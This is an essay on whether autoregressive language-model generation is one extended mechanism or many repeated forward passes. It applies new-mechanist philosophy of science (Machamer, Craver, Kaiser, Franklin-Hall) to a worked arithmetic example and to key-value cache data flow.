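# Autoregressive generation: one extended mechanism or many repeated runs?

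## What happens when a language model writes, and what is a mechanism?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character. To write a reply, software runs the network, picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This procedure is called autoregressive generation, and most chatbots work this way.

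Many philosophers of science hold that explaining something means describing the mechanism that produces it, including its parts, what they do and how they fit together. This account is hard to apply to autoregressive generation. A language model writes a three-hundred-word reply by running the same network several hundred times, and after the first run, each run's input includes the text that earlier runs produced. It is not obvious whether these runs form one long mechanism or several hundred short ones. Anyone explaining why a model gave a particular answer has to take a view on this, if only by deciding where to start looking.

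### The generation loop

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains one pass through the loop using the prompt "Every effort moves you". A tokenizer, a program separate from the network, splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a common fragment such as "un", "der" or "stand" (*Context Collapse*, 2026).

The network looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token in a table learned in training. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each of which revises the vector at every position. Part of this revision is done by attention, which weighs the vectors at earlier positions and mixes in information from the relevant ones. A mask prevents each position from drawing on later tokens. Chen (2026) explains in *How Generative Models Generate* that older recurrent networks carried information about the text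 so far in a running hidden state, whereas attention draws on many earlier positions directly.

After the last layer, the network has a score for every token in the vocabulary at each position in the text. Only the scores at the final position matter for writing, because they concern what may follow the whole prompt. Software outside the network turns these scores into probabilities and chooses a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, sometimes after a "temperature" setting sharpens or flattens them, or a cut-off removes all but the top few candidates. If the chosen token is a comma, the software appends it, and the network's next input is "Every effort moves you," with the comma included. The key-value cache stores earlier internal results to reduce recomputation, but the network still cannot start on the next token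 until it has this one. The loop stops when the chosen token is a special end-of-text marker, the output reaches a length limit, or the application's own stopping rule is met.

A forward pass, or pass, is one run of the network through all its layers. A step is a pass followed by choosing a token and adding it to the text. The prefix is all the text that exists at a given step, including the prompt and any output so far. An episode is everything from the prompt to the end of the output. The model is the network, which outputs only probabilities. The system also includes the sampler, the loop, and any surrounding tools and other software. Strictly speaking, the system writes the text, because the model alone doesn't choose tokens or add them.

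### The formula and what it leaves out

Textbook accounts sum up the procedure in one line:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. For three tokens, this is p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂). If there is a prompt z, every factor is also conditional on z, as in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026).

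The equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any joint distribution. Chen stresses that autoregression is a modelling principle, not an architecture. Engineers have built recurrent networks, convolutional networks and transformers (the attention-based design behind today's language models) on it, and have used it to generate images pixel by pixel and sound one sample at a time. Knowing only that a model fits the formula therefore doesn't tell you how it computes any of the factors.

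The formula also doesn't show how hard each factor is to compute. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, cite the example of a text that consists of a number followed by its prime factors. A program that can work in any order picks the primes first, multiplies them, and puts the product in front. A left-to-right generator that has only the text so far to rely on must commit to the number first and then find its factors, which it cannot do efficiently unless factoring is easy. The target distribution and its factorization are the same in both cases, but the computation required is very different.

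The formula also doesn't fix the number of passes. Given a finished text, a network can compute every factor in a single pass, since all the tokens are already there. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) relies on this, and so does training. Writing the same text takes one pass per token, because the network needs token t before it can compute token t + 1. The same formula covers both the single pass used to score a text and the several hundred used to write it, so it doesn't help us decide how many mechanisms were at work.

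### Seventeen times twenty-four

Suppose a user asks a model for 17 × 24, and the model writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408". This is a very short chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. If each number and symbol counts as one token and spaces don't count, the line has 17 tokens, or 18 with the end-of-text marker.

| Pass | Token or tokens added | What the prefix holds by then |
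|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 × 20 = | the question, then the start of the line |
| 5 | 340 | the question and "17 × 20 =" |
| 6–10 | , 17 × 4 = | the first partial product |
| 11 | 68 | the first partial product and "17 × 4 =" |
| 12–16 | , 340 + 68 = | both partial products |
| 17 | 408 | the whole sum, up to the last equals sign |
| 18 | end-of-text marker | the complete line |

Eighteen tokens is a rough count because tokenizers differ, but it is good enough for this purpose. In the source code of Docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.5.1*, a tokenizer library, the pattern for Llama 3 and for OpenAI's cl100k vocabulary groups up to three digits, so 340 stays in one piece. The pattern for Qwen2 takes digits one at a time, which brings the line to 28 tokens, and separate tokens for spaces would add several more.

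Pass 1 takes in the entire question and gives probabilities for the first token of the reply. At pass 5 the prefix ends in "17 × 20 =", and the system adds 340. From pass 6 onward, 340 is part of the input, just as the user's words are, and no later pass can change it. (Diffusion models, the main alternative in image generation, start from noise and revise a draft repeatedly, so nothing is final until the end.) When the system writes 340 again at pass 13, it can copy the number from the text. If the sampler had drawn 350 at pass 5, the remaining thirteen passes would all have had 350 in their input.

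The formula applies to the line. If each of the eighteen tokens had a probability of 0.99 given what came before, the whole line would have a probability of 0.99 to the eighteenth power, or about 0.83, and the system would write something else roughly one time in six. But the calculation doesn't explain why the answer was 408. One person might point to what the network did at pass 17. Another might say that only an easy addition was left by pass 17, and that the real explanation is the two partial products and whatever led the model to split up the problem.

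### What philosophers mean by a mechanism

For much of the twentieth century, the leading account of explanation was the covering-law model, which holds that to explain an event is to derive it from laws of nature and particular facts. A well-known problem is that derivations can run in directions that explanations can't. For example, one can derive the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. The philosophers now known as new mechanists started instead from how biologists explain things, which is mostly by finding out what parts are involved and how they act on one another.

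The best-known definition of a mechanism comes from *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000). It defines mechanisms as entities and activities organized so as to be "productive of regular changes from start or set-up to finish or termination conditions". Its standard example is the signal between two nerve cells. One neuron releases transmitter molecules, the molecules drift across the gap and bind to receptors, and the receiving cell's voltage changes. The entities are the neurons, molecules and receptors, and the activities are releasing, drifting and binding. A complete description shows how each stage brings about the next, and the stages can fork, join or form cycles. Mechanisms can also contain other mechanisms. The opening of a sodium channel is a component in the mechanism that changes a cell's voltage, which is in turn a component in the mechanism of signalling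 between cells.

Later authors found parts of this definition too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) records a minimal version that many of them now share, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organized activities and interactions are responsible for it. This version drops the word "regular" to include mechanisms that work only once or only occasionally. A mechanism may also be stochastic, which matters here because a random draw can decide each token. But it has to be active, so a file of network weights on an idle disk is not a mechanism in this sense, just as an engine that is switched off is a machine but not a mechanism at work.

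The minimal definition is of a mechanism *for a phenomenon*, and new mechanists take this phrase seriously. A mechanism is always for some behavior that somebody wants to explain, and what belongs to it depends on what contributes to that behavior. In the arithmetic line, the phenomenon might be that 340 follows "17 × 20 =", that the line ends in 408, that the model splits the problem up instead of answering at once, or that it gets products of two-digit numbers right in general. Explaining the first seems to require looking at pass 5 and perhaps a little before it. The last is a capacity, which the model has whether or not anyone ever asks it for 17 × 24. Philosophers have proposed further criteria for drawing a mechanism's boundaries, to be applied once the phenomenon is fixed.

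### Cause or component, type or run

"Responsible for" covers two relations, which the philosopher Wesley Salmon separated in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with a balloon that expands because its temperature rose. This explanation is etiological, meaning that it cites the causal history of the event. A constitutive explanation instead describes the mechanism underlying the expansion, in which the molecules inside the balloon move faster and hit its wall with more force.

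Pass 17 gives 408 a high probability. The causal history of that result includes step 5, which put 340 into the text, and step 11, which put in 68. The activity of the layers during pass 17 underlies it. These two explanations are compatible. But if the phenomenon is the whole process of getting from the question to 408, step 5 becomes a component of the mechanism rather than an earlier cause. Much of the dispute about autoregressive generation is over whether an earlier step belongs to the history of an answer or to the mechanism of answering, and the minimal definition alone doesn't settle it. The Encyclopedia notes that a mechanism can be pictured as a process extended in time between an input and an output, in which the same entity appears repeatedly, sometimes with a new activity and sometimes with the same one. So the fact that one network runs eighteen times doesn't rule out a single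 mechanism.

The word "same" is also ambiguous. When biologists describe how cells make proteins, they usually mean a type of mechanism, not what happened in one cell on one occasion. Machamer and colleagues use the term "mechanism schema" for an abstract description of a type, such as "DNA → RNA → protein", which someone can fill in with the details of a given case. In the arithmetic example, every pass uses the same weights, so in one sense the same mechanism operates eighteen times. But this only means that the eighteen runs share a type, and they could still be either eighteen mechanisms or eighteen stages of one.

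Even the easy sense depends on how much detail the description includes. According to the Encyclopedia, no single level of detail is the correct one for judging whether two mechanisms are of the same kind, but once someone has chosen a level, there is a fact about whether they are. Passes 5 and 13 are alike if each is described as a network turning a prefix into probabilities, but they may differ under a more detailed description. Both lead to the token 340, but at pass 5 the network has to get the number by multiplying or from memory, while at pass 13 it can copy it from earlier in the line, quite possibly using different parts of the network.

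### Neural networks as mechanisms

Applying this philosophy to neural networks is a recent project. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study complex trained networks much as biologists study organisms, because the organization that matters in them comes from training, not from a designer's plan. Their main example is an image classifier, InceptionV1. Chris Olah and colleagues traced a group of its curve-detecting neurons back through five early layers and some 50,000 parameters, and described in a few sentences how simple line detectors combine into curve detectors. They then set the weights of a fresh network by hand to match that description, and its responses closely resembled the original's. Kästner and Crook regard this reconstruction as a severe test because a wrong description would probably have failed it.

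Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, adopts the vocabulary of Machamer and colleagues. For an image classifier, the set-up conditions include the initialized parameters, to which an input image is then added, the intermediate activities are the transformations in the layers, and the termination condition is a set of probabilities for the possible labels. Rabiza also considers the objection that a network is only a mathematical specification, which computers simulate with matrix arithmetic, and so lacks the physical parts that a complete mechanistic explanation would list. Rabiza replies that explanations of networks are "mechanism sketches", which leave out physical detail on purpose and are good enough for most questions about what a network does. That seems a fair answer for what happens within a single pass. But an image classifier is an easier case than a language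 model, because it finishes after one pass. A language model's system uses the probabilities at the end of a pass to pick a token and then starts the next pass, so it's much less clear that they are a termination condition.

A language model does predict the next token, but saying so only restates the behavior that needs explaining. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call it the "Re-description Fallacy" to dismiss questions about mechanism on this basis. Explaining the behavior requires finding its causes, and they adopt the interventionist test, under which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible change to X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything else in the system stays fixed. Saying that the system wrote 408 because 408 was the most probable token fails as an explanation by this standard, because it doesn't identify what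 made 408 probable.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what goes on inside trained networks, don't agree on what they are looking for. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that the field has no common formal definition of a "mechanistic description". In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose five principles for getting from observations inside a network to conclusions about its mechanisms. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is a single true way to divide a network into parts. A neuron's firing is a simple activity at one level and a whole mechanism of ion channels at the level below. Neither level is more real, and which to use depends on the aim, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception.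 Their discussion is about the parts inside a network, but generation raises the same question about how to divide a process over time.

There are three possible answers for that case. The first is that a whole response is one mechanism and the passes are its stages, so the eighteen passes from "17" to the end-of-text marker make up a single process. The second is that the mechanism is one turn of the loop, and a response results from running it repeatedly, much as a neuron fires repeatedly. The third is that generation is an interaction between an agent and its environment, in which the network acts on the text through the tokens it leads the system to add, then responds to the updated text.

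## How do philosophers decide where one mechanism ends and another begins?

According to Machamer and colleagues, a mechanism's identity depends on the entities and activities that make it up, on its start and finish conditions, and on its functional role. Most of the later debate is about how to decide which entities and activities belong. Some philosophers have added a criterion from the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon, who grouped things by how strongly they interact. The four resulting criteria are endpoints, relevance to the phenomenon, strength of interaction and functional role, and they don't all divide the line "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408" in the same way.

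### Endpoints

Machamer and colleagues use the sodium channel, a protein in the membrane of a nerve cell, as their worked example. At rest, the inside of the cell is at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside. When a voltage change spreading along the cell reaches the channel, it repels positive charges on a corkscrew-shaped part of the protein. The corkscrew rotates and opens a pore. A hairpin-shaped part then moves into the pore, and its charges let only sodium through. Sodium ions flow in and raise the voltage inside the cell to a peak of around +50 millivolts.

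The description starts when the voltage change arrives and stops once the sodium is inside. Something earlier caused the voltage change, and the sodium has further effects, so neither point is a beginning or an end in any deep sense. Machamer and colleagues accept that set-up conditions may result from earlier processes, but say scientists idealize them into a static slice of time. They call the finish a "privileged endpoint", such as rest, equilibrium or a finished product. An endpoint can be privileged because it is what somebody set out to understand or create, or because it is the last stage of what people take to be a single, unified process. The first reason depends on what somebody wants to know, and the second can't settle a dispute about whether the process is a single one.

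A forward pass fits this pattern very well. Earlier steps produced most of the prefix that pass 17 takes as input, but the prefix is a fixed text by the time the pass begins, so treating it as a static starting point requires no idealization. The pass ends with a definite product, the probabilities. The sodium channel fits less well because its "stages" are one continuous process that people divide up for convenience.

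The whole calculation also has a clear start, the user's question, and a clear end, 408. To explain why a particular token followed a particular prefix, someone can start at the prefix and stop at the probabilities, or just after, when the sampler picks a token. To explain why the model answered 17 × 24 with 408, they have to start at the question and follow the generation through step 17. That explanation leaves out pass 18, which leads to the end-of-text marker, but an explanation of why the reply stopped there would need to include it.

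Machamer and colleagues also avoid the word "input" for set-up conditions, because most of what is present at the start, such as the shape of the channel, is part of the mechanism. The network's weights are part of the mechanism in the same way. The text is harder to classify. At pass 17 the number 340 is already in the prefix, so it could count as part of that pass's mechanism, while step 5, the activity that put it there, stays outside.

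### Relevance to the phenomenon

Endpoints don't tell us which of the things happening in between belong to the mechanism. A neuron gives off heat while it fires, and a model writes commas while it multiplies. In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Carl Craver proposed a test based on what neuroscientists do in the laboratory, which he called mutual manipulability. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, restate its conditions. What a component does is relevant to the behavior of a whole if

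1. the component is part of the whole,
2. some change to what the component does changes the behavior of the whole, and
3. some change to the behavior of the whole changes what the component does.

Their example is a roundworm that backs up when someone taps it on the head. To find out whether a certain touch neuron is part of the mechanism, researchers can disable the neuron and see whether the worm still reverses, stimulate it and see whether the worm reverses without a tap, or tap the worm and record whether the neuron fires. An experimenter could test step 5 the same way, by swapping 340 for 350 to see whether the answer becomes 418, then asking for 18 × 24 to see whether step 5 now gives 360. If both changes appear, step 5 passes the test for being part of the mechanism.

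Critics, chiefly Michael Baumgartner with Alexander Gebharter and Lorenzo Casini, objected to the third condition. Craver had taken his idea of manipulation from James Woodward's theory of causation, in which an ideal intervention on X affects Y only through X. Nobody can intervene that way on a whole with respect to its own parts, because changing the whole already involves changing some of the parts. The philosopher David Lewis had similarly pointed out that saying a whole sentence doesn't cause one to say its first half. In the same way, writing the arithmetic line doesn't cause the writing of 340, because writing 340 is part of writing the line. The test therefore seemed either to require an impossible experiment or to treat the part-whole relation as causal.

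Craver and colleagues agree that wholes and parts don't cause each other, and they redescribe the experiments by treating the phenomenon as a process running from an input, the tap, to an output, the backward movement. "Intervening on the whole" then just means supplying the input. Disabling the neuron after a tap tests whether the process can reach its output without it. Stimulating the neuron tests whether it can drive the output, and recording from it tests whether the input drives it. Each experiment tests an ordinary causal claim about earlier and later stages. On this view, something is a component because it lies causally between input and output, an idea they develop from Harinen's *Mutual manipulability and causal inbetweenness* (2018).

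They also require that the activity an experimenter produces be of the same kind and in the same range as the activity that normally occurs. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes the touch neuron fire faster, but it can't kill the neuron. Extreme artificial stimulation can, so its effects may fall outside the normal range. Crude edits to the arithmetic line can fail the same requirement. If someone replaced 340 with "banana" and the reply became incoherent, that would show that a stray word can disrupt the model, but very little about what 340 does in a normal run.

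Whether step 5 is a component of the mechanism or an earlier cause depends on what we choose as the input. If the input is the question and the output is 408, step 5 is a component, provided the question leads to 340 and 340 leads to 408. If the input is instead the prefix ending in "340 + 68 =", step 5 happened before the input and is only part of the causal history.

### What the test can't exclude

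Craver and colleagues treat passing their test as sufficient evidence that something is a component, but not as a requirement. One reason is that parts can be redundant. If a surgeon removes one of a person's two kidneys, the other usually compensates, so the balance of the blood doesn't visibly change even though both kidneys had been working. A model might likewise be able to get 408 directly from the question, and so still answer 408 when 340 is replaced with 350. That result wouldn't prove that 340 did nothing in the original run.

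Another reason is that some components don't respond to the input. The bottom bracket of a bicycle holds the spindle that the pedals turn. The bicycle needs the bracket to work, even though pedaling doesn't change it and altering it won't drive the bicycle forward. A language model's weights are similar in that they stay the same whatever the user asks.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, reply that a test which can only let things in never tells us where a mechanism stops. This seems right, and it is awkward for anyone who hoped to get a boundary out of it. They also find three different meanings in "causally between":

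- *On a path.* The component is a link somewhere on a causal path from input to output. Two of the three experiments would be enough to show this, and the matching requirement would have no work to do.
- *In an active process.* Influence actually runs from the input through the component to the output in some single set of circumstances. Baumgartner and Casini construct a case in which every experiment succeeds, but under different background conditions, so that influence never gets all the way through.
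- *Modifying the process.* The component affects how the process goes, as the bracket does. But pedaling has no effect on the bracket, so the bracket isn't causally between pedaling and moving. If it counts anyway, it is hard to keep out gravity and the temperature of the air.

The active-process reading matters most for generation. Suppose researchers find on one set of prompts that the question determines whether 340 appears in the text, and on another set that a 340 in the text affects the final sum. They haven't yet shown that the question led to the answer through 340 in any single run. The last reading is also a problem, because any principle that counts the weights as part of the mechanism may also count the data center's power supply.

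The test does at least show that the visible edge of an object need not be the edge of a mechanism. Kaiser, in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms* (2018), notes that the mechanism of muscle contraction includes transmitter molecules outside the muscle fiber, and that the mechanism by which a gecko sticks to a surface includes things in the gecko's surroundings. The sampler is outside the network in the same way, but it is on the path from the question to 408. (Writers on extended cognition use the same test to argue that devices outside the head can be parts of a thought process.)

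### Strength of interaction

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the things inside each part interact more strongly with one another than with anything outside it. He illustrated the advantage with two watchmakers who are constantly interrupted. One builds stable sub-assemblies and loses only the one in progress, while the other builds each watch as a single whole and has to start again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says evolution should tend to produce nearly decomposable organisms, because damage to one part needn't disable the rest. It adds that algorithms now exist for finding clusters of strongly interacting components in a network of causes.

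This criterion favors treating each pass as a separate mechanism if the link between passes is weaker than the links between layers within a pass. Each layer works on everything the previous layer produced, while the visible link from one pass to the next is a single token. But later passes also read the key-value cache, so the strength of that link depends on how much of the cache they use.

The arithmetic suggests another division, because the two partial products don't depend on each other. If the model got 17 × 20 wrong, it could still get 17 × 4 right, and the error would reach the answer only when the model added the two products. This is much like the first watchmaker's bench. Judged by which results depend on which, the line divides into three blocks (passes 1–5, 6–11 and 12–17), rather than forming a single mechanism or one per pass.

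Kaiser doubts that interaction strength can determine a mechanism's boundaries. Strengths are hard to compare, and researchers have to choose a threshold to suit their purposes. The criterion also fails to exclude background conditions and side effects, which can interact strongly with a mechanism without contributing to the phenomenon. Kaiser thinks the criterion may help identify biological objects such as populations and ecosystems, but not the components of mechanisms. Strengths are very hard to compare in a language model, because there is no obvious common scale for how much a sum depends on a written number and how much one layer depends on another.

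### Functional role

Machamer and colleagues use "function" to mean the role something plays in a mechanism. The heart's function is to pump blood, and it has that function because pumping helps deliver oxygen and nutrients to the body. Craver, following the philosopher Robert Cummins, describes assigning a function as looking upward to the larger mechanism that the item contributes to. One item can therefore have several roles. For example, an engine's intake valve has one role in running the engine and another in making noise.

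Every pass supplies probabilities for the next token, so all eighteen have the same role in the loop and look like repetitions. In the calculation, they look like stages because their roles differ. Pass 5 yields a partial product, pass 13 brings that number back for the addition, and pass 17 yields the total. But calling 340 a partial product already assumes that it is part of a larger calculation. We therefore have to decide which mechanism we are talking about before we can use the criterion to identify what a step does within it.

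Justin Garson's stricter view of function might do better. On this view, something is a mechanism for a phenomenon only if a selection process favored it for producing that phenomenon. For language models, that process would be training, which gives some support to both ways of drawing the boundary. Training on next-token prediction scores each prediction separately, so it favors whatever makes a single pass accurate, while training that rewards correct final answers favors whatever makes the whole sequence come out right. Many current models have had both kinds of training.

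### The quarter-neuron problem

The criteria disagree, and Franklin-Hall argues in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (2016) that even careful use of them wouldn't rule out bad divisions. Consider a neuron that releases transmitter molecules when other transmitter molecules reach it. The textbook explanation mentions receptors, channels, ions and membranes. Franklin-Hall offers a rival that cuts the neuron crosswise into four chunks. Incoming transmitter changes the state of the first chunk, each chunk changes the next, and the fourth releases transmitter. Every statement in this account is true and describes a real causal connection, but it is still a terrible explanation, and a theory of mechanisms ought to explain why.

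The tests that mechanists had proposed don't rule out dividing a neuron into quarters. Instruments can detect the properties of a quarter-neuron, and an experimenter can manipulate one quarter to affect the next. Quarter-neurons also pass the test of mutual manipulability, because changing one changes what the cell does, and exposing the cell to transmitter changes each quarter.

Franklin-Hall then considers requiring that parts have stable properties. If any degree of stability is enough, quarter-neurons qualify. If only the most stable parts count, biologists would have to explain everything with basic physics, since even proteins fall apart outside a narrow range of acidity. A middle position requires only that the properties relevant to the behavior last as long as the behavior does, and quarter-neurons also meet this requirement. Leaving the decision to scientists' judgment would be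 like defining a species as whatever taxonomists call a species.

The 2021 redefinition doesn't remove the difficulty, because quarter-neurons also lie causally between the incoming and the outgoing transmitter. It is easy to build an equivalent for generation, such as the stretch from the middle layer of pass 5 to the middle layer of pass 6. This stretch begins and ends with half-processed vectors and includes the choice of 340, and no one would offer it as a stage in the calculation. Yet changing what happens in it can change the final answer, and changing the question can change what happens in it.

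Simon's criterion gives a reason to prefer cuts between steps to cuts through the middle of a pass. According to the Encyclopedia, cutting through a dense tangle of interactions makes it hard to find simple generalizations about how the pieces affect one another, whereas only a few variables matter at a good joint. A cut between steps falls where the system has just added a readable token (although the cache complicates this), while a cut through the middle of a pass falls across thousands of numbers. But nobody has to value simple generalizations above everything else, and the criterion still leaves several possible divisions, since single steps, the three blocks and the whole line all begin and end between tokens.

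### Interests first, then causal facts

Most mechanists reply to the charge that boundaries are arbitrary by saying that people choose which phenomenon to explain according to their interests, and causal facts then determine what is relevant to it. Kaiser describes a realist version, in which a mechanism's boundary no longer depends on anyone's purposes once somebody has specified the phenomenon fully enough. The Encyclopedia treats a blend of this kind, called "perspectival realism", as roughly the default position in the field.

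Some philosophers are less realist than this. William Bechtel gives more weight to scientists' interests and mental capacities, and Kaiser reads his recent work as denying that mechanisms have boundaries until scientists impose them. Franklin-Hall agrees that the world doesn't determine which behaviors we should explain, and concludes that calling the levels of mechanisms features of the world would go too far.

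In the arithmetic line, the number of mechanisms depends on which phenomenon we want to explain. If we want to explain how the question led to 408, there is one mechanism, which includes whatever lies on the path between them. If we want to explain why 340 followed "17 × 20 =", there is another, much shorter mechanism. Someone who wanted to explain each token separately would have eighteen phenomena and eighteen mechanisms. These answers are compatible because the short mechanisms can be parts of the long one. So there is no single correct count of the mechanisms in a reply, just as there is no single correct count of the processes in a cell.

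However, somebody has to choose both an input and an output to specify the phenomenon fully enough, and that choice already sets much of the boundary that the causal facts were supposed to set. "Why 408?" names only an output, and moving the input from the question to the last equals sign moves step 5 out of the mechanism. Relevance also determines what is in a mechanism but not how to divide it into stages. Two people could agree that everything from the question to 408 belongs to one mechanism and still disagree over whether it has seventeen stages or three.

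Researchers' interests don't determine whether the phenomenon they choose is real. The Encyclopedia points out that researchers often find they have misdescribed what they set out to explain and have to redescribe it. For example, someone might try to explain how the model gets 408 by adding two partial products, 340 and 68. Suppose the model still writes 408 whatever numbers an experimenter puts in their place, and further tests rule out a backup route of the kind kidneys have. Then the model didn't get 408 by adding the partial products it wrote out, so there is no long mechanism from the first product to the final sum to explain.

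## What carries over from one step to the next?

If 340 helped to produce 408, something had to carry it from step 5 to pass 17. An ordinary transformer can do this through both the token 340 itself, which joins the prefix, and the key-value cache. These two routes enter the network at different places and carry very different amounts of data.

### Up through the layers, or back to the bottom

At every layer, attention computes three vectors from the vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. Modular's *How does an LLM work?*, a guide for engineers, describes the query as the kind of information to collect from other positions, the key as the kind of information a position offers, and the value as the information itself. Attention compares the newest position's query with the keys at earlier positions, then adds up the values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query.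 Computing each later token requires the same keys and values, so the software stores them in a cache.

Pass 1 fills the cache for the whole question. Each later pass processes one new position and adds its keys and values without changing the older entries. At pass 5, the new position is the equals sign in "17 × 20 =", and the top layer's output there makes 340 a likely next token. At pass 6, the new position is 340.

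Suppose the network has 80 layers and has worked out 340 by the end of layer 60 in pass 5. Once the sampler picks 340, the token enters pass 6 at layer 1, so all 80 layers can process it. Pass 6 can also get the result from the cache, but not until layer 61, when only 20 layers remain, because layer 61 is the first to compute its keys and values from layer 60's output. If pass 6 works out something more by layer 70, pass 7 can't get that from the cache until layer 71. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, call cached results "depth-frozen" for this reason. The top layer's output never enters the cache, because no higher layer computes keys and values from it.

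This limits how long a calculation can run without going through the text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes a grid with layers running upward and positions running to the right. Inside the network, information can move up or right but never down. A chain of dependent operations that avoids the tokens can therefore go through at most 80 layers, however many passes the system makes. A chain that uses the tokens gets another 80 layers with each pass, or 1,440 over eighteen passes. If a task needs a long enough chain, the model has to put some intermediate results into the text. Multiplying 17 by 24 is probably too short a task to force this, which is one reason to think 408 may have come straight from the question.

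### Seventeen bits and 327,680 bytes

Llama 3, Meta's family of open models, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so one token can carry just under 17 bits (2¹⁷ = 131,072). It usually carries much less. If the token 340 already had a probability of 0.99, learning that the sampler picked it gives only about 0.015 bits.

The cache is far bigger. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates how much it grows with each token:

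2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

The first 2 is there because each position has both keys and values. The model has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (sets of keys and values that work in parallel). Each key or value consists of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. *KV-LTM* (2026) gets the same figure from the published configuration file of the later Llama-3.3-70B. That figure is 2,621,440 bits, more than 150,000 times what a token can carry. By the end of the arithmetic line, the cache has grown by about 5.6 megabytes, while the seventeen tokens would fit into 37 bytes.

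These numbers make the cache look like the main link between steps. But figures in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) and *Minima-KV* (2026) show that the numbers vary a lot between models.

| Model | Cache growth per token, in bytes |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 405B | 516,096 |
| Llama-3 70B | 327,680 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 327,680 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70,272 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65,536, plus a state of fixed size |

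The number of bytes a model carries from one step to the next mostly reflects how engineers chose to store the information. In Qwen3.6-27B, three in four layers replace ordinary attention with a recurrent design, whose memory doesn't grow with the text. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it compresses its keys and values and stores about a fifth as many bytes per token as Qwen-2.5. That isn't good evidence that its steps affect one another only a fifth as much.

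### The text already fixes the cache

A deeper problem with the byte count is that anyone can, in principle, delete the cache and rebuild it by running the network on the text again. This works because the keys and values at a position depend only on the weights and the tokens up to that position.

In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six small models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters. They generated 30 tokens with the cache, then generated them again without it, rerunning the entire text at every step. They used greedy decoding so that random sampling couldn't affect the comparison. All 30 tokens matched in all six models, and the runs without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. As a shortcut, they also tried rebuilding the keys and values from stored vectors. This was exact for ordinary attention but failed for the keys in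 layers where attention covers only a sliding window of recent text.

In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) ran three models on grade-school math problems with and without the cache, using FP16, a 16-bit number format, and generating up to 128 tokens each time. The outputs always diverged somewhere, even under greedy decoding. They trace this to rounding. The two methods add the same numbers in a different order, and in low-precision arithmetic (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). When they switched to 32-bit numbers, the differences in tokens disappeared.

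It isn't clear why Qasim and colleagues saw no such differences, since their 16-bit format rounds more coarsely than FP16. Their much shorter outputs may be part of the reason. The only information the cache adds to the text is the effect of earlier rounding. That can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, but the cache holds no conclusions that rerunning the model on the text would fail to recover.

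All of this assumes that the weights stay the same and that nobody tampers with the internals. An experimenter who edits the cached values for 340 may change the later tokens without changing the existing text. So the cache is a cause of what follows, even though in a normal run the text and the weights determine everything in it. If someone types "17 × 20 = 340" into the model's reply by hand, the network computes the same keys and values as if the system had generated those tokens. Neither the text nor the cache records whether 340 was a near certainty or a fluke when it was sampled, though the network could recompute its probability from the earlier text.

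### Does the cut between steps survive?

Near-decomposability favors cutting a process where the link between its parts is weakest. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, each layer passes 8,192 numbers (16,384 bytes) per position to the next. A token passed between steps takes only 17 bits, but each new position also adds twenty times as much data to the cache as one layer passes to the next at that position. The gap between steps therefore looks like an excellent place to cut if only the token counts as the link, but a terrible one if the cache counts too.

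An argument from near-decomposability for one mechanism per pass needs the passes to be linked only by text and to do separate work, but they can't meet both conditions at once. If we leave the cache out of the count because the network can always recompute it, pass 17 has to redo everything that passes 1 to 16 did, including the work that led to 340, and all eighteen passes have to process the user's question from scratch. The passes then share only text, but their work overlaps almost completely. With a cache, each computation happens once, but megabytes of internal results connect the passes.

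A weaker claim still holds. The prefix and the weights are enough to calculate the probabilities of what comes next, without any other information about the earlier steps. This is another reason to treat the prefix as the set-up condition of a mechanism that starts at a given step. But the set-up condition is the whole prefix, not just the most recent 17 bits.

### One pass or eighteen?

Counting passes is also an unreliable way to count mechanisms, since a network can process a text in one pass even if it took many passes to generate.

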